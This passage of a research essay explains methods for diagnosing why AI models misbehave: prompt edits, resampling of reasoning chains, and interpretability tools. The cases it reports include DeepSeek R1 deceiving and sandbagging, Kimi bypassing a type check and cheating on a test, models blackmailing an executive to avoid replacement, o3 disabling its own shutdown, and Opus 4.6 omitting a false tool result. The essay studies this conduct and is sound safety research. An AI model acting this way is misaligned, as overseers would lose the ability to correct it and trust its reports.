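The researchers next edited the scenario to attribute the tampering to an employee who objected to the weapons work. If concern about the weapons had been the main cause of R1's deception, this should have made little difference. Instead, R1's rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 7.4%, while the same edit at most halved the rate in other models. Aditya and Gerson infer that R1 deceived to stay consistent with its earlier self.

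R1 might instead have trusted a note from itself more than one from a stranger. A grader found doubts about the note in R1's reasoning in 12.2% of runs when the note came from the earlier copy and 16.6% when it came from the employee. That difference is too small to explain the drop, assuming R1 wrote its doubts down.

The effect also depended on the note's last line, in which the earlier copy hoped that its successor would understand. R1 deceived considerably less when the researchers deleted that line or replaced it with advice that the successor make up its own mind. R1's consistency is therefore partly a response to an appeal, and this test gives little reason to expect consistency without one.

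### Too many errors to fix

The clearest example of testing by prediction concerns Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which the model has to add an automatic check to a piece of software and then save its changes. The check looks for type errors, which are places where code uses the wrong kind of data. The existing code has many of these errors, so the check blocks the model from saving. The model can fix them all or disobey its instructions by bypassing the check, which it does in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often mentions how much work the fixes would be.

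If the model takes the shortcut to avoid work, it should do so less often when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of shortcuts fell smoothly. If the model had instead misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that interpretation when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did. The smooth fall is also consistent with a model that tried to fix the errors and couldn't, so the remarks about effort are important evidence that it was avoiding work.

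A preference for less effort could still be either misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the model knew that the user would object. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew this would try to hide the shortcut. They let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, including a narrow option that would leave out the shortcut. Kimi chose the narrow option no more often after taking a shortcut than after doing the job properly. The essay concludes that the laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment. It adds that this could easily be wrong, because the model might have recognised the test, found the choice confusing or had some other reason not to cover up.

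### Edits that change too little or too much

Each of these experiments relies on the edit doing what the investigator intended, and Aditya and Gerson describe several edits that did not. One was in a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model finds a document saying that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, the developer will not release it and will erase its knowledge of the subject. DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs, which looks like self-preservation. But its reasoning showed a lot of uncertainty about what the user wanted, and it sometimes took the document as a hint that it should do badly.

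The obvious way to test whether R1 misunderstood what the user wanted is to tell it. The researchers added a sentence explaining that the aim was an accurate picture of the model's maximum ability, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. Its chains of thought show it acknowledging the new sentence and then arguing its way around it, so the edit had not removed the confusion. The result therefore doesn't show that confusion explained less than half of the behaviour and self-preservation the rest.

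More thorough edits reduced the rate to 6.3%. In one, the researchers deleted a remark about deciding whether to deploy the model and marked the warning as a comment for developers. In another, they moved the warning into a log of deleted text. The model could tell from the log that the policy still applied and that the developers had not wanted the model to see it. Similar edits reduced sandbagging by OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero, although Aditya and Gerson are less confident about that model because they could not read its full chain of thought.

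An edit that makes a bad behaviour disappear may not reveal its cause, because with enough attempts somebody could probably find such an edit for almost any behaviour, including deliberate behaviour. The sandbagging result is stronger because two quite different edits targeted the same confusion, and neither simply told the model to do well. A sharper test would keep the wording equally confusing and change only what happens to a model that scores highly. The model's scores should then change if it was underperforming because of that consequence, but this is less likely if it was merely following a supposed hint.

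An edit can also introduce a new cause of the behaviour. In the secret-number test, Kimi K2 Thinking opened the file containing the answer in 76.8% of runs. To test whether it cheated because it thought its abilities were being assessed, Aditya and Gerson presented the task as a casual guessing game. Cheating fell to 56.5%. But the casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which is a different reason to look in the file. Removing the pressure of assessment may therefore have reduced cheating by more than the observed 20 points.

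A strong cause can hide the effect of a weaker one. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden reduced Kimi K2.5's disclosures by only six points, which could be chance. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal triggers and a cue that the company was misrepresenting itself, the same change reduced disclosures by 16 points, from 19% to 3%.

An OR gate, as in a fault tree, produces much the same pattern. Suppose that Myanmar gives the model a sufficient reason to disclose in 16.5% of runs, independently of its other reasons. The expected totals are then:

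- other reasons produce disclosure in 3% of runs: 1 − (0.97 × 0.835) = 19%
- other reasons produce disclosure in 59% of runs: 1 − (0.41 × 0.835) = 66%

The country adds less in the second case because many of the runs it could affect would end in disclosure anyway. This calculation matches the observed 19% and comes close to the observed 65%, but it overestimates the rate for Myanmar when the misrepresentation cue was still in place. The rate for Sweden was then 13%, which implies about 27% for Myanmar, but the researchers observed 18%. Unless that gap is chance, the reasons also interact in some other way. Finding such interactions requires testing factors together as well as separately, and five factors already have 32 combinations.

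Aditya and Gerson's main safeguard is to read the model's reasoning before and after an edit to see whether it interpreted the edit as intended. They also recommend testing the same factor with several different edits, since these are unlikely to share side effects. Karvonen and colleagues, who automated the design of such edits, used another model to filter out edits that changed several things at once. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed check, which holds one response fixed and measures how a change to the prompt alters the model's probabilities for each next token. This helps show where in the reasoning the change has an effect.

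### Rerunning the reasoning

Investigators can also leave the prompt alone and change the chain of thought. A model could write many different chains of thought from the same prompt, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that studying only one of them is a poor way to find causes. Their method, resampling, cuts the reasoning off just before a chosen sentence and lets the model continue from there many times. They then compare the outcomes of runs in which the model wrote something different with the outcomes of runs that kept the sentence:

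importance = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the share of runs that end in outcome x without the sentence, Q(x) is the share with it, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. If the sentence makes no difference, the result is zero.

When researchers remove a sentence, the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later, which makes an important idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the idea returns, and use the number of attempts needed to get rid of it as a measure of its "resilience". They can then calculate importance using only runs in which the idea never came back.

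They also found that who writes the replacement matters. In tests where models might blackmail or expose people, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The models often ignored or quickly overrode the handwritten sentences because they did not fit the surrounding reasoning. An investigator who inserts a handwritten doubt and sees no change therefore can't conclude that doubts don't affect the behaviour.

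Aditya and Gerson used resampling to check their explanation of DeepSeek R1's deception. They had R1 continue its reasoning while they rejected every sentence that relied on who had written the note. The deception rate fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This supports the idea that R1's reasoning about its earlier self contributed to the deception, but the drop was only about a third as large as when they changed the note's author. The rest of the effect may have come through sentences their grader missed, or may never have appeared in the reasoning.

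Resampling can also show when a decision takes shape. Kimi K2.5 cheated in only six of 99 runs of the secret-number test. When Aditya and Gerson had the model continue from the opening paragraph of one cheating run, which focused on the task's rules and limits, it cheated in 25 of 29 new runs. Kimi K2 Thinking also cheated more often when its early reasoning discussed the test itself and not just the maths. But it typically did not mention cheating until 88% of the way through its first chain of thought, so a reader trying to find the moment of decision would probably look too late in the text.

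Some causes affect a model's reasoning without appearing in any sentence that an investigator could remove. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence, because the hint had slightly biased many steps. For example, hinted models wrote "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, 30% less often.

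### The blackmail test

Anthropic researchers (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) ran the best-known test of whether models act to preserve themselves. A model working for a company learns that an executive called Kyle intends to replace it and is having an affair. Many models threaten to expose the affair.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The essay describes such prompts as seemingly harmless, but this one directs the model's attention to its own survival. The drop shows that the instruction contributed a good deal to the blackmail, but it doesn't show whether the instruction gave the model a motive or brought out one that it already had. The remaining 18% also needs an explanation.

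Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail in the same scenario from each of four openly available models, then resampled every sentence 100 times. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, were the easiest to remove and disappeared after one to four attempts. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two possible outcomes, 0.003 would correspond to a change in one outcome's probability from 50% to about 46%. Sentences in which the model made a plan, such as to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

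Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is mostly a justification added afterwards. That is a reasonable reading of the sentences, but a weaker argument against a survival motive. Their experiment with hints shows that something can influence a whole chain of thought without being mentioned in it. A wish to survive could likewise affect which facts and plans the model considers, and deleting the sentences that mention survival would then change little.

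Models can resort to blackmail, however, even when their goal doesn't conflict with the company's. A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an analysis of a related test, quoted a variant from Anthropic's original report in which the researchers gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement had the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed Kyle. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the situation. These experiments test what triggers the behaviour, not what in training made models capable of it.

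### Survival or unclear instructions?

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown. In its test, a model working through a series of maths problems learns that asking for the next problem will shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues for a simpler cause than a drive to survive. The user wants the model to finish the problems and also to accept the shutdown, and it can't do both. DeepMind's researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for the next problem:

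| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear priority for the shutdown over all else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which the developers will wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the maths is finished | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which is far below the original 93%.

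Gemini's reasoning supported this explanation. In 89% of the runs in which it disobeyed the advance instruction, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the comments, one of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway.

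Palisade also tested clearer instructions in its follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. The strongest version states that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance fell, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted. This is the best evidence against DeepMind's explanation, because if the models were simply unsure which instruction took priority, Palisade's wording should have stopped the resistance. The follow-up is not a direct reply to DeepMind, since Palisade published it while DeepMind was still preparing its analysis.

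DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. One difference is that DeepMind also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini sometimes accepted the shutdown by doing nothing, which counted as disobedience. This difference can't explain Palisade's remaining cases, because Palisade counted only successful sabotage. DeepMind argues that the behaviour is so sensitive to wording that the test is too noisy to reveal a mild preference for survival, and it accepts that such a preference may exist. The two sets of results support this conclusion better than the stronger claim that ambiguity explains all of the behaviour.

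Some readers thought the analysis missed the point. One argued that a model with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. On this view, Gemini followed that reasoning, and a clear enough instruction merely outweighed it. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general drive to survive, and much easier to control, because the user can change or limit the task.

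DeepMind's experiments don't show whether unclear instructions or this kind of reasoning about goals caused the resistance, because both would produce the results in the table. The version in which the shutdown comes after the maths is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't separate these two explanations, since a model with no task left has nothing to protect by staying on. One commenter suggested giving the model the competing goal through fine-tuning instead of the prompt. If the model then resisted shutdown without any conflicting instructions, ambiguity could not be the explanation.

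### What a failed prediction is worth

Palisade's result raises the question of how much a failed prediction should count against a hypothesis. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little unless they have strong reason to believe the test would have worked. Experiments on models go wrong easily, and R1's response to the added clarification shows how a sound hypothesis can fail a badly designed test.

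To see why, suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a model conceals its shortcuts, and they design a test that has only a 30% chance of working. If the test works and the model does conceal its shortcuts, the result will look suspicious 90% of the time. Otherwise, it will look suspicious 5% of the time. A suspicious result should raise the investigators' estimate from 50% to about 86%, while an unsuspicious one should lower it only to about 42%.

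The advice is dangerous if investigators treat "very little" as "not at all". Five negative results from independent tests of this quality should lower the estimate to about 17%, but someone who dismissed each one as a bad experiment would stay at 50%. Counting only the successes is worse, because a long series of tests will produce false alarms even on an innocent model. Investigators therefore need to report every prediction they tested, including the ones that failed.

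Investigators also need to be equally forgiving of rival hypotheses, because if they excuse only the failures of the explanation they prefer, they will believe it whatever the evidence. If a test for concealment could find none because the experiment was bad, a prompt could fail to remove shutdown resistance for the same reason.

A positive control, a case where the investigator already knows the answer, can help show whether a test works. Suppose a control raises the chance that the concealment test works from 30% to 95%. One innocent result should then lower the estimate from 50% to about 13%. Anthropic's simulated Hugging Face attack included such a control, a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat.

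For Kimi K2 Thinking, the researchers could instruct a copy of the model to hide its shortcuts and then offer it the same choice of review. If that copy also failed to choose the narrow option, the test could not have detected concealment, and the original result would provide almost no evidence about whether Kimi knew the user would object. If the copy usually chose the narrow option, the original result would be fairly good evidence that Kimi wasn't hiding anything, but not conclusive, because a model ordered to hide its work may do so more readily than one that hides it unprompted.

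## What can a model's internals show about the cause?

Counterfactual edits can show what in a prompt triggers a behaviour, but several internal processes could connect the same trigger to the same behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those processes. Researchers interpret a network's activations, then change them to test their interpretation.

### Finding features

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts.

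A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate this mixture. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together, with a penalty for using too many. Researchers call these directions features, and name each one by working out what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common.

As Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training rewards a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding the activation, whether or not people can understand the directions it uses. A feature's name is a hypothesis added later. If a feature is active on insults and little else, an investigator can claim that the activations distinguish insults from other text. To find out whether the network uses that distinction when it writes an answer, the investigator has to intervene on the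 feature.

### Changing activations and tracing paths

In steering, as the model runs, researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations or subtract one from them. If the behaviour changes, the feature can influence it. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of the activations from one run into the other. For example, if a model names Paris as the capital of France, but names Rome when researchers copy in part of its activations from a question about Italy, the copied part probably carries information that affects the answer. Patching inserts values that the network produced itself, whereas steering can use a strength that never occurs in normal use.

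*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that feature analysis describes activations in isolation, so researchers also study circuits, the connected parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour. An attribution graph maps such connections for a single prompt by estimating how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

Šekrst and Geld describe an example from work by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably have failed if the graph had been wrong about the path.

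The graph described Haiku only indirectly, through a replacement model that the researchers had trained to imitate it using parts that people can inspect. A replacement can produce the right outputs by a different route from Haiku's. The swap reduces this worry because "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself, but the swapped features still belonged to the replacement. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, so investigators can't make one for every odd transcript.

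### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders are much easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the reconstruction loss:

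L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description, AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt, and E is the average over many activations and descriptions. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation, h̄, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The versions for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

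The loss rewards descriptions for being useful to the reconstructor, not for being true or readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, then penalise it for drifting too far from that style. They had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point in a text, so the verbalizer begins by learning to write plausible guesses.

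The descriptions nevertheless carry real information. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line contained a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. In roughly half the attempts, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description did not work on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

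These tools support different claims:

| Tool | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations distinguish one kind of text from others |
| Steering | A direction can change the behaviour |
| Activation patching | A part of the activations carries information that can change the output |
| Attribution graph | A possible path from input to output on one prompt, which interventions can test |
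| Natural language autoencoder | A hypothesis about what an activation contains |

### The tool said 492

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising output from its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such transcript. The user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt included a statement that users could not see tool outputs and an instruction to report results accurately. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

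The transcript fits at least two explanations. The model may have decided to mislead the user about what the tool had returned, or it may have already worked out the answer and relied on that.

The text descriptions favoured the second explanation. They indicated that the model had calculated 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's result. They also referred to deception and to an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave 491, not before it.

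The timing matters because a plan to deceive has to exist before the deception. A language model computes the activations at a token after it has chosen that token, and uses them to choose what comes next. The activations at "491" therefore cannot have caused the model to write "491". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

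That conclusion would be weak if it rested only on the missing references, because natural language autoencoders can miss things. In the same research, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, yet the descriptions of activations next to those remarks did not mention it. The attribution graph provides better evidence because it supports another cause and does not depend on the verbalizer's choice of words. While the model was reading the problem, features for "ends in 91" became active. When it later produced its answer, it drew on both the stored result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the stored result.

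The timing does not fully clear the model of deception. When the references to deception appeared, the model had not yet written anything about the conflict, and the activations at "491" could have influenced the rest of its answer. The model may have chosen 491 by relying on a stored calculation, but it left out 492 after registering the problem. Under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of "knowingly", that omission is harder to dismiss as a mistake than the choice of 491.

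Changing the difficulty of the arithmetic could test the explanation further. If a stored answer overrides the tool's result, the model should report the tool's result, even a false one, when the arithmetic is too hard to do while reading. If the model is disposed to misreport tools, the difficulty should matter less.

### From insecure code to a persona

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers, and the model misbehaved well beyond coding. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad misbehaviour after narrow training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

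Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their activation had increased, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment without making the model incoherent.

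The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature, and OpenAI calls it a "misaligned persona" feature in its summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Adding this feature to the original model made the model misaligned.

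Some of the top ten of 1,000 features may look impressive by chance, so the reverse test is important. When the researchers subtracted the same features from the misaligned models, misalignment fell. The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the behavioural test did not detect misalignment until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

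Their explanation is close to Marks and colleagues' later account of how training selects a persona. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining, and the character's other habits then appear in unrelated conversations.

A single evil character doesn't fully explain the results. Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm or satire. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. The case was also unusually easy to investigate because Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will and had a copy of the model from just before a short fine-tuning run.

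### Finding causes without a "before" model

The features that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. If a developer trains a model on rude medical advice in French, features for French and medicine may increase more than any feature for rudeness. OpenAI addressed this problem in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) with a method that needs only the misbehaving model.

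The researchers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each feature and each token of the prompt, they estimate how much less likely the answer would become if they reset the feature to its average value:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation, and g is the gradient. The gradient measures how the answer's loss (its negative log-probability) responds to small changes in the activation. Suppose g · d is −0.2 and the feature is 3 units above its average. Then δ is 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average would make the answer about 45% less likely. A feature 10 units above its average would score zero if small changes in it had no effect on the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt, then subtract the acceptable answer's scores from the bad answer's,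 which removes much of what the two have in common.

The formula assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size, which may be false for large changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore test the 100 highest-scoring features by steering and compare them with random features. In a model with emergent misalignment, more of these 100 features changed the behaviour than of the 100 ranked highest by change in activation. The same was true of a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs.

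The researchers were surprised that the same feature ranked first in both investigations. It was most active on angry political writing, and they named it "provocative". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This suggests that two anomalies that look quite different to an evaluator can share a mechanism, though it may also mean that pushing a model towards extreme language makes many kinds of bad answer more likely.

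OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also examines features that had become weaker. The feature that decreased most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. Suppressing features of this kind in the original model had only a limited effect, so OpenAI describes them as protective and the misaligned personas as actively driving misalignment. This resembles an AND gate in a fault tree, with the malicious persona and the lost protection as the two causes. But the repair is only limited evidence that the lost protection was a cause, because a strong push towards calm, practical advice might suppress misbehaviour whatever had produced it.

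*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside OpenAI, found both changes in four openly available models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

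### Is it really a persona?

In the strongest challenge to the persona account, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as prompts become less like the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each test prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data.

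That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and averaged each bin, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the best result. In three of the four training sets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer harmfully. The insecure-code data did not have this confound and still showed the pattern.

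Li and colleagues also tested whether models fine-tuned on different data share a misalignment direction in their activations, as Soligo and colleagues had suggested. They fine-tuned one model on bad medical advice, which made 4.48% of its answers misaligned. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model reduced the rate to 1.30%. Removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased it to 15.28%, so using a direction from different training data can make a model more misaligned.

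Their evidence against a general evil persona is less convincing. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models playing an evil character, either because the prompt told them to or because it contained eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning simply gives a model an evil persona, they reasoned, distance from the training data should matter equally in all three cases. These are the correlations that Li and colleagues found between distance and harmfulness:

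| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |

Only the fine-tuned models show a strong negative correlation throughout, but Olmo shows one almost as large when it is just told to be evil. This does not show up in that column's average of −0.082. The results count against a persona that is active in every situation. They are compatible with a persona that fine-tuning ties to situations resembling the training data, and Wang and colleagues' steering results would then explain what happens inside the model in those situations. Researchers could test this combined explanation by measuring whether the toxic persona feature also becomes less active as prompts get further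 from the training data.

Other accounts try to explain why the broad change occurs at all. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests this is because the network already has a set of directions for personas that fine-tuning can use. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different kind of damage, in which a model partly loses its ability to keep characters distinct and stable. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to preserve how its characters answer questionnaires. If the Assistant still became harmful, the collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

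By late 2026, there was good evidence that persona features could be used to control misalignment, since two groups had used them to produce and remove it in several models. Researchers agreed much less on whether these features are the whole mechanism.

### Useful descriptions, false details

The most obvious problem with natural language autoencoders is that their descriptions contain invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models. The text the model had been reading contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in them. Lek and colleagues also trained a similar autoencoder themselves. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave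 the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

The same descriptions were informative enough that another model, seeing only the description, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The reconstruction loss allows a description to contain false claims and still be informative, because a wrong name may still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about to reveal somebody's real name. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions, false claims increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in theirs. Neither result supports treating a better reconstruction score as a sign of greater accuracy.

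Investigators can check a description's claims about the text against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading for themes and confirming findings with other methods. Claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and compares reconstructions with the wrong activations to measure how much agreement to expect by chance. Lek and colleagues changed the training method so that the reconstructor must use the description to help remove noise from activations. This limited the growth in false claims while keeping most of the gain in usefulness.

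A verbalizer's description of an activation can include claims that the text does not support but that are still true of the activation, and these may be the most valuable claims. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Descriptions of their activations contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is some evidence that a verbalizer does more than rewrite the nearby text, although it might have guessed the word from the hints.

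### Features that accompany a behaviour without driving it

A feature can be active whenever a model misbehaves and still have nothing to do with the cause, like the French feature in the model trained on rude medical advice. Steering with random features for comparison, as OpenAI did, guards against this mistake. Steering in both directions and at strengths that occur in normal use is also useful, because extreme steering can show what a feature can do without showing what it did in the incident. Attribution helps show what it did in the incident, since a feature scores highly only if it was active on the prompt.

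Establishing what an influential feature means is harder. Anthropic reports that on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations indicated awareness of being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a feature for artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way, without any belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own data give this objection some support. The measure also indicated awareness of testing in two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

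Researchers could separate the two meanings with a control. They could put genuine requests into benchmark format, or have people discuss evaluations in ordinary chats, and see whether the measure rises. If it does, the measure at least partly reflects format or topic.

### Patches that create their own path

Patching can make an unused part of a network look important. Suppose one internal signal varies with the country in a question, but no later part of the network uses it. A second signal could change the answer, but it stays constant in normal use. If researchers patch a direction that mixes the two, the difference in the first signal also shifts the second, and the answer changes. They may then conclude that the model normally uses this direction to answer, although the patch created the link between the first signal and the answer. Patching each signal separately would expose the error,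 because neither patch alone would change the answer.

Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied that researchers can still use explanations found by such methods to predict and control the model, as recounted in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). Both points can be right, but an investigator trying to establish what caused an incident needs evidence that the path was active at the time.

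Researchers can also make the opposite error and rule out a part that was producing the behaviour, because removing it may change nothing if another part takes over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as several pathways each being sufficient for the same result. Removing suspected parts together, as well as one at a time, can reveal the backup, for the same reason that Aditya and Gerson needed to change several factors in a prompt at once.

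### Eighty-five circuits for one answer

Even after looking inside a model, investigators may still be unable to tell which of several explanations is true. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two acceptable combinations.

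The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in all. The researchers also started with two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as expected under each procedure. Both procedures had perfect matches, 159 in total.

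Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. These are toy networks, and a language model uses its parts for far more tasks, so we can infer little about Claude or GPT-4o from these numbers. But the results show that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly without being the only explanation of it.

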